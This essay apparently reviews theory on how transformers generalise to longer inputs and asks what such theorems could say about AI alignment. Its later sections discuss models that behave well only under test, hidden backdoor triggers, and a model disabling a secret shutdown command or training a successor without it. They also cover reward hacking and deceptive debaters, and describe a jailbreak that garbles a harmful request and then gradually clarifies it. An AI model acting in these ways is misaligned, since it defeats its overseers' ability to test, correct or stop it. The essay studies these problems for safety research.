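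More persuasively, Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to change how well networks generalised. For parity, they labelled each bit and had the network write down whether the count so far was odd or even each time it came to a 1, so that each step needed only a short program. Every network trained on up to 40 bits was perfect on 50. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the network write the answer backwards, because carrying starts from the last digit. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50 digits, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. But written steps worsened the results for finding the most frequent symbol, where steps that seem natural to a person made the task harder to program in RASP-L.

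Huang and colleagues tested the C-RASP version on eight such tasks and 17 "regular languages", sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers handled the longer strings in the 13 languages with programs and failed in the other four. Among the eight tasks, they also failed on parity, addition and copying with repeats. Older measures of difficulty predicted much less. For example, transformers handled longer inputs when finding the majority but not when adding, even though shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can add numbers and can't find the majority.

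One of the four failures is surprising because the task is easy to state. Given a string of a's, b's and e's, the network has to determine whether the last symbol other than an e is a b. A recurrent network only has to store one symbol to do this. C-RASP can count symbols and look back a fixed distance, but it can't find the latest a or b when any number of e's may follow it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) cites the C-RASP result as the explanation for why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on tasks of this kind.

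These results come from selected networks. Huang and colleagues tried several sizes and learning rates, kept the networks with 100% accuracy on the trained lengths, and chose the one that did best on lengths from 51 to 100. They did this because networks with perfect accuracy in training could still behave differently on longer strings. The successes therefore show that at least one ordinary training set-up finds the general solution, not that every set-up does. The failures are more convincing, because they occurred even with the most favourable settings the search found.

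### Shortcuts

A transformer can also be right on every training input by using a method that works only up to a certain length. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied tasks that a simple machine does one symbol at a time. For parity, the machine has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them each time it reads an a. The machine takes T steps to read a string of T symbols, whereas a transformer has far fewer than T layers. Liu and colleagues proved that shallow transformers can still get the right answers by working in parallel, and found that transformers trained by gradient descent learn such shortcuts.

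A shortcut for parity could count the a's and look up the result in a table that lists 0 as even, 1 as odd, and so on up to 50. This is right on every string of up to 50 symbols, but the table has no entry for 51. Perfect accuracy in training therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the step-by-step rule. A program that works in parallel can still be right at any length, as the one for comparing a's with b's is.

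*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the C-RASP prediction failed: the set of strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them. This set has a C-RASP program for every k, because the program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Longer strings can have more b's but no more than k a's, so the theorem implies that the idealised learner will eventually succeed. Yet in experiments, transformers failed to length-generalise even for k = 50.

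Zetzsche and colleagues' explanation is that the program's length matters, not just its existence, as Zhou and colleagues had conjectured. The parity program needs a separate check for each even number up to k, while "more than k a's" needs only one comparison, with a number about log k bits long. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. This bound is exponential in k for the parity task but only polynomial in k for the comparison. They report that transformers did much better on the comparison. The explanation is plausible, but an upper bound can't show that the parity task needs that many strings.

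The conjecture by Zhou and colleagues is hard to refute, which is the opposite weakness. Addition in the usual order has a RASP-L program when the digits are labelled, though a long one, but networks failed on sums with long carries until the researchers added more such sums to the training data. This fits the condition about varied data, but nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough, so a failure can always be blamed on too little variety.

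### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem does not give a value for N₀, the required length of the training inputs. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) asked whether this length can be calculated from the complexity of the target program. Their measure, length complexity, is the smallest N such that if two programs of at most that complexity disagree on some string, they also disagree on a string of at most N symbols. A learner that has seen every string of up to N symbols can then rule out every wrong program within that complexity limit. For one-layer C-RASP programs, N grows at most as the square of the largest constant in the program.

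For general C-RASP programs, nobody can calculate such an N. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved this even for programs with only two layers. They showed how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. Multiplication is the hard part, since C-RASP can only add and compare counts. They encode 2 × 3 = 6 as the string

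xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

which has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks that at every y, the number of z's so far exceeds the number of Z's by the number of x's, and that at every Y the two are equal. Each block must then contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product.

If we could calculate N, the training length required, we could run the program on every string of up to N symbols and find out whether the equation has a solution. But Matiyasevich proved, in answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can do this for every equation. So N grows faster than any computable function of the program's size, and no learning algorithm can always determine whether its training strings are long enough.

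This result requires a transformer that can count without limit. Real computers round every number, including those inside attention, and Yang and colleagues proved that a bound exists for transformers that round this way. The bound is exponential in the network's size and precision, and in the worst case it can't be much lower. For example, a one-layer transformer with 10-bit numbers can accept exactly the strings with at least 1,024 a's, so on every string shorter than 1,024 symbols it behaves like a network that accepts nothing.

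Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combine the length of the training strings with their number. They imagine a machine that reads a string and checks whether the trained network and the target function still agree. With rounded numbers, this machine moves through a chain of at most C states without ever going back. Once it can move no further, extra symbols reveal nothing new. If training uses N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of size s, the error rate on longer random strings is at most

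(s/(s − 1)) × B / (N × a),

where B depends on the sizes of the networks and the confidence required, and a is the chance of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.

With two symbols and C = 20, a is about one in a million for K = 20, 4.9% for K = 30, 56% for K = 40 and 99.7% for K = 60. Going from 20 to 40 symbols cuts the number of strings required by a factor of about 590,000, while going from 40 to 60 doesn't quite halve it. Below 20 symbols there is no guarantee. Henry and colleagues also proved that for some tasks the error does depend on N and a in this way, and they report experiments in which, for the same total number of symbols, training on fewer, longer strings worked better than training on more, shorter ones.

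The formula for C gives values far too large to be useful for language models. For a model with 12 layers, 64 numbers per attention head, 16-bit precision and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C exceeds 10^47 symbols, even with an unspecified constant in the formula set to 1. The guarantee also assumes a learner that picks at random among the networks that fit the data, or one that returns any network that fits. Yang and colleagues note that length generalisation is always partial in practice. Transformers have generalised from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but their performance always gets worse once inputs get long enough.

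### From longer strings to real use

I think these experiments are good evidence that a theorem about an idealised learner can be informative about ordinary training. Researchers mostly predicted correctly which tasks the networks would succeed or fail on by studying the tasks alone, although the training met few of the theorem's assumptions. But a theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail, so the support for these predictions comes from the experiments, which used small networks, artificial tasks and inputs of modest length.

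The researchers could make this prediction because they knew that only the length would change, and could either write the correct rule as a short C-RASP program or prove that no C-RASP program for it exists. A company that releases a language model doesn't know how the prompts will change or how to write good conduct as a C-RASP program, so it can't work out how long that program would be or whether a shorter one fits the training data equally well.

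The predictions of failure may be easier to use, because they can apply to one component of a task even when nobody can formalise the rest. An assistant that must follow the most recent of several conflicting instructions, however much irrelevant text comes afterwards, has a task much like finding the last symbol that isn't an e. Small transformers did that perfectly in training but failed on longer strings. A large language model might manage it, but its developers would have good reason to test it on conversations much longer than those it was trained on.

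## What such theorems could and could not say about alignment

A theorem proves a precise statement, and "this AI will do what I want" is not precise. The researchers who predicted how transformers handle longer inputs could write down the right answer for every input, but nobody can do that for good conduct.

Aaronson raises the problem while discussing debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. Well-known theorems in complexity theory show how a weak verifier can get the truth out of a powerful, untrustworthy prover, but they assume that someone has already stated the disputed claim mathematically. Aaronson asks how anyone would do that for the claim that an AI will be nice, and whether doing so isn't "90% of the problem".

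Mike Winer of ARC says it would be enough to have a well-defined function, even one too slow to use, that scores how good a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world are. People have failed for millennia to reduce morality to a short list of rules, so current plans put the question off. In one, the AI defers to what its user will want later. In another, it acts on its best guess about what an idealised future version of the user would want. Winer favours a more modest plan in which the AI keeps the user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future self. But if the user's later verdict sets the AI's score, the AI can raise it by influencing the user as well as by improving the world. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects to wait years before testing a solution. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that society's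 demands will change as AI becomes more capable, so any fixed definition of safety will become inadequate.

This is a strong objection to any theorem that a system is aligned, but a weaker one to narrower theorems. A theorem that a model gives the same answer whether or not the prompt looks like a test needs no definition of a good answer, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. A theorem that a detector flags fewer than one output in a trillion is also precise, although someone must separately show that the detector flags disasters.

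Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects theory to contribute in a limited way. In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he says he doesn't expect "proofs of safety of any kind". He hopes instead for theories with plausible assumptions, theorems that follow from them, and experiments that check whether the assumptions seem to hold.

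Debate shows why the experiments matter. Its original theory assumed that the AI systems could answer every question. Beth Barnes then had people debate each other, and found that a debater could sometimes fool the judge and win by steering the argument into a confusing area. AISI now asks theorists for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate would at least return a model's genuine best guess when the answer is uncertain.

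### Certifying a model on every input

Agarwal argues that certification would fail even if we had a definition of alignment. Suppose a verifier classifies a model as aligned or misaligned. It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned model, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

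Half of Agarwal's argument uses the NP-hardness of checking what a ReLU network does on every input. The other half covers models that can run any program, and uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Given any program P, one can build a model that behaves well while it runs P in the background, then misbehaves if P ever stops. Deciding whether the model is aligned would decide whether P stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Agarwal accepts that today's language models can't run every program, because they have fixed context windows and rounded numbers, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

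A tractable verifier can test a model on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, some aligned model and some misaligned model give identical outputs on all of them. A verifier that uses only those outputs must classify both models the same way, so it will be wrong about one.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights. In Agarwal's example, a model receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its single weight θ. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. An aligned model with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests elsewhere can't separate them. But a verifier that has the weights can compare θ with 0.05. Even a verifier without the weights could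 test x = 0.05, where the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Agarwal also proves that after n tests a sound verifier must reject aligned models across at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range of θ, but the proof moves the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its tests.

Agarwal also claims that the evidence barrier would remain if P equalled NP. But a verifier could then use the weights to decide in polynomial time whether a ReLU network satisfies a simple rule on every input. So the argument establishes separate limits on testing and on reading weights in the worst case, but not a single barrier to every kind of verifier.

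An experiment in the same paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast method that passes ranges of values through the network certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive at 64% and above. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so checking the corners of the pieces would give an exact answer. The inconclusive results come from the method's loose bounds, so they are weak evidence about what can be proved.

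Completeness is also the easiest property to give up. A developer only needs a verifier that accepts some model worth using, even if it rejects other aligned models. Programmers already use checkers that reject some correct programs, and they rewrite their code until it passes. Gross's proposal to restructure networks so that proofs become easier follows the same idea. Nobody knows how much ability a large model would lose from such restructuring.

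Agarwal describes what can be achieved by giving up one of the three properties. Exact solvers can verify small components, such as a controller with limited inputs, if exponential worst-case running time is acceptable. Faster methods can give sound guarantees over a restricted set of inputs. Ordinary evaluations work on large models but can certify a bad model. Agarwal recommends stating, for every safety claim, which property is given up, which inputs are covered and what falls outside the claim. This is sensible advice whether or not the three-way impossibility holds.

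### How much communication agreement takes

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as reaching agreement and asks how much communication that requires. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents begin with different beliefs and private information about which state is real. They announce the scores they expect and update their beliefs as they listen. They agree when, with high probability, every two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective.

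Nayebi assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and no adversary, so that any difficulty can't be blamed on their limitations. Even so, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Settling one number to within 0.01 takes about 7 bits, which is where the logarithm comes from, and in the worst case agreeing on one objective doesn't help with the next.

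Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but that depends on how many values there are. For 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 660,000 bits if the constant is 1. That is 83 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. The bound becomes prohibitively large if every possible state of the world has its own objective, or if all eight billion people take part, which makes N² greater than 6 × 10^19.

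A second lower bound grows with the number of states, D. The agents need at least a constant times M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states, so even two agents with one objective and ν = 0.1 would need over 10^29 bits. But this bound applies only to methods in which the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way and each bit can shift the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor. In the worst case, all the states are linked only by a single chain of possibilities.

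Agreement is always possible eventually. As long as two agents disagree, someone will soon hear a surprising message and rule out some states. After at most about N²D messages per objective, the agents' beliefs are compatible with a common starting point. An older theorem of Aaronson's then limits how long their estimates can keep wandering before they come close together. The total is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

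messages, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For two agents, one objective and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1.28 million plus 4D, ignoring constants.

Nayebi argues that practical settings can only be harder than this idealised one. That is true of the worst case, but real people and a model trained on their writing don't start from the worst possible pair of beliefs. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, receives nearly 5 × 10^14 bits before anyone begins to correct its behaviour. Those bits still count towards the lower bound, but developers supply them anyway to make the model capable. The framework also makes alignment look easier in one respect, because it leaves out lying, and a deceptive AI could announce whatever score would end the conversation.

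The paper also says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and limited samples, because the samples don't adequately cover rare states with a high loss. As remedies, Nayebi suggests agreeing on a short list of values and concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. Aligned-PAC learning allows for the second remedy by setting a separate requirement for road hazards.

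### What a useful result would have to establish

A developer may want to know whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. To answer this, a theorem would have to bound how often the model misbehaves on prompts that the developer can't yet sample, or identify the cue that reveals a test and show that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. The sparsity theorem does neither, because it assumes that the distribution of the features the model uses stays the same after release.

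AISI also proposes studying whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would misbehave, a problem it calls eliciting bad contexts. If so, testers could produce prompts realistic enough to reveal the misbehaviour. Elicitation isn't always possible. For example, a model that misbehaves when shown the factors of RSA-2048 only needs to multiply two numbers and check the result, so its weights needn't help anyone find the factors. AISI therefore asks whether elicitation is possible for a restricted kind of model, a small circuit that calls on subroutines we understand only roughly. Most encryption needs large circuits, so it might be harder to hide a trigger in a small one.

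To estimate how probable a catastrophic output is, the developer needs a description of the inputs, a detector for catastrophes and a very accurate estimator. A model that answers a billion prompts a day will answer 3.65 trillion in ten years, so keeping the expected number of catastrophes below one requires a failure rate below 1 in 3.65 trillion. An estimate with an error of one in a million would be useless. The detector has to be just as accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion, a model that never causes a catastrophe will still produce about 3,650 false alarms over the same period, and the estimated failure rate can't fall below one in a billion. Some catastrophes are also hard to recognise from a single output. Winer's examples include a model that sabotages the training of its successor, which then causes the disaster. The theorem about wide random networks provides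 only the estimator, and only for networks with random weights.

Certifying that a network has no hidden trigger requires proving a claim about every input, which is NP-hard in the worst case. The evidence for undetectable backdoors makes a general method even less likely. A defender could instead try to recognise the trigger when it arrives, but a result about deception would need to cover triggers from outside the distribution the defender can sample.

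Developers might also want to hide a trigger of their own. Aaronson imagines a secret shutdown command that even the model can't find in its own weights. But the model may still be able to disable the command, either by wrapping itself in a program that replaces any output resembling a shutdown or by training a successor without the command. A useful theorem would show that the model can't remove the command without losing abilities it would try to keep. Aaronson leaves open how to state that formally.

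Telling whether a model produced a good output for the wrong reason is harder still. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a model reports that a vault is secure. In training, the report is usually right because the camera shows the inside of the vault. After release, the camera might show the same picture because someone has taped a photograph over the lens. ARC wants to explain why the model normally does well, then check whether that explanation also accounts for each new output.

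The difficulty is deciding how detailed the explanation should be. If it includes only the model's reliance on the camera, the taped photograph counts as normal. If it also includes the usual lighting, a power cut sets off the alarm. A definition has to separate differences in mechanism that matter from those that don't, without relying on the judgement of a person who sees only the picture. Winer says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set it aside. If it worked, it would address both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. It might also help with the specification problem, because it could distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good on camera.

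### ARC's pipeline

ARC's plan combines several of these results. ARC would record advice while a model trains, use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate was acceptably low. Winer lists five ingredients for the plan.

| Ingredient | What exists |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of model | Algorithms for some random systems, including wide random networks |
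| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | Early ideas, with no non-trivial case fully understood |
| A way to handle real inputs | Simple examples and a list of technical questions |
| A definition of what to align the model to | Almost no recent work |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture |

Training against an estimate also requires a better estimator than the table suggests. In the best test on rare events, ARC's typical error was under 30%. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model all have the same true failure rate, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a typical size of 30%. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be only about 3% of the true rate, so a developer who picks that version will think it is over 30 times safer than it is. Gradient descent searches far more than 1,000 versions, and if some change to the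 weights makes the estimate too low, training will favour that change. Winer therefore says the estimator must be robust against an adversary. The matching sampling principle guarantees accuracy only on average over contexts, so proving it would not be enough.

### Prompts from the real world

Most of ARC's results assume inputs from a simple, known distribution, such as random bits or Gaussian numbers, but a developer has only a collection of past prompts. Winer suggests fitting a description of the inputs to those prompts, then working out mechanically what the model does on inputs that match it.

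For example, suppose each input is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. The model fails if the input exceeds 4, which happens about 32 times in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 73% chance of containing no failures. But the same sample determines the mean to within about 0.01, and the failure rate calculated from that estimate has a typical relative error of about 4%.

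This works because we assumed a Gaussian distribution. If one input in 10,000 came from a second group centred on 5, the true failure rate would be nearly four times the estimate. The sample would contain only one such input on average, so the mean would hardly change. Rare kinds of prompt matter most for safety, and they are also the ones a fitted description is most likely to leave out.

Winer trusts samples of the inputs because nobody has optimised them to fool us. That is true of requests for homework help, but people trying to break the model do optimise their prompts. In one attack that Irving describes to The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, the attacker garbles a harmful request until the model no longer recognises it as harmful, then makes it gradually clearer, searching near the point where the model starts to refuse. According to the podcast's host, AISI's testers have always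 managed to break through a model's safeguards, although it is getting harder. A failure rate of 10^−18 on ordinary prompts gives little reassurance if an attacker can find the failure by searching. To address misuse, a theorem would have to bound what an attacker can find with a given amount of computation.

### Whether theory can arrive in time

The Cognitive Revolution's summary of the interview calls models' ability to recognise evaluations "an open and growing problem". This makes theory more urgent, because it weakens evaluations, the method that developers rely on most. Irving says that developers plan to control advanced systems with practical safety measures and a lot of monitoring, in the hope that AI systems will then help to find better solutions. He thinks this might work, but that it won't be more than about 99% reliable, and that the measures could all fail for the same reason.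 Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers helps only if the text reflects what determines the answer, and a model that can recognise a test might learn to leave that out.

ARC's full pipeline looks unlikely to be ready soon. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success. The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems can now do some of the mathematics. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample that disproved ARC's conjecture that one can always improve on sampling. Winer says the search for estimators splits easily into separate projects, such as one for transformers and another for Turing machines. AI systems could presumably work on many of these at once.

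Irving was more cautious early in 2026. He said that Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had no chance of proving the existing theorems of singular learning theory, though it might in a few years. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so that judgement may already be out of date. He also said that a system, however capable, can only prove a statement that someone has made precise, and that much of alignment theory isn't precise yet.

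The first circuit version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture turned out to be trivially true, so an AI system asked to prove it could have returned a correct but useless proof. Irving says that ARC publishes its conjectures with a warning that a solution may show that ARC asked the wrong question. He finds that this warning puts some theorists off, but considers it an honest description of the field.

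A proof may also be wrong. Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but the computer can't check that the formal statement means what people intended. Proofs in ordinary language are easier to produce but harder to trust. Irving says that a paper he worked on about confusing arguments in debate had a flaw, and that he and his colleagues were revising it. A theorist whom AISI funds gets the best results by having one model write a proof and a different model check it, because a model checks its own work less strictly. This catches more errors, but two models can make the same mistake. If people don't trust the AI that writes the proofs, a computer can still safely check its Lean proofs, but people need to check the definitions those proofs use.

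AI-written mathematics is therefore most likely to help with well-posed problems, such as finding estimators for particular architectures, proving hardness results or looking for counterexamples. It will help less with anomaly detection or the specification problem until someone finds the right definitions. AI systems might suggest definitions too, but people would have to judge them without a proof checker.

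Some results could be useful long before anyone completes ARC's pipeline. If theorists proved that a whole class of oversight methods must fail, developers would know not to rely on it. Theorists can also study systems more capable than any that exist, which experimenters can't. Irving describes a debate experiment in which a program checked that the debaters' quotations were real. When the researchers turned the check off, honest debaters still won. Honesty should have lost its advantage against a sufficiently skilled liar, so the models must have been unable or unwilling to lie well. The experiment therefore couldn't show how debate would work with a model that does lie well. A theorem could, if its assumptions about that model were right.
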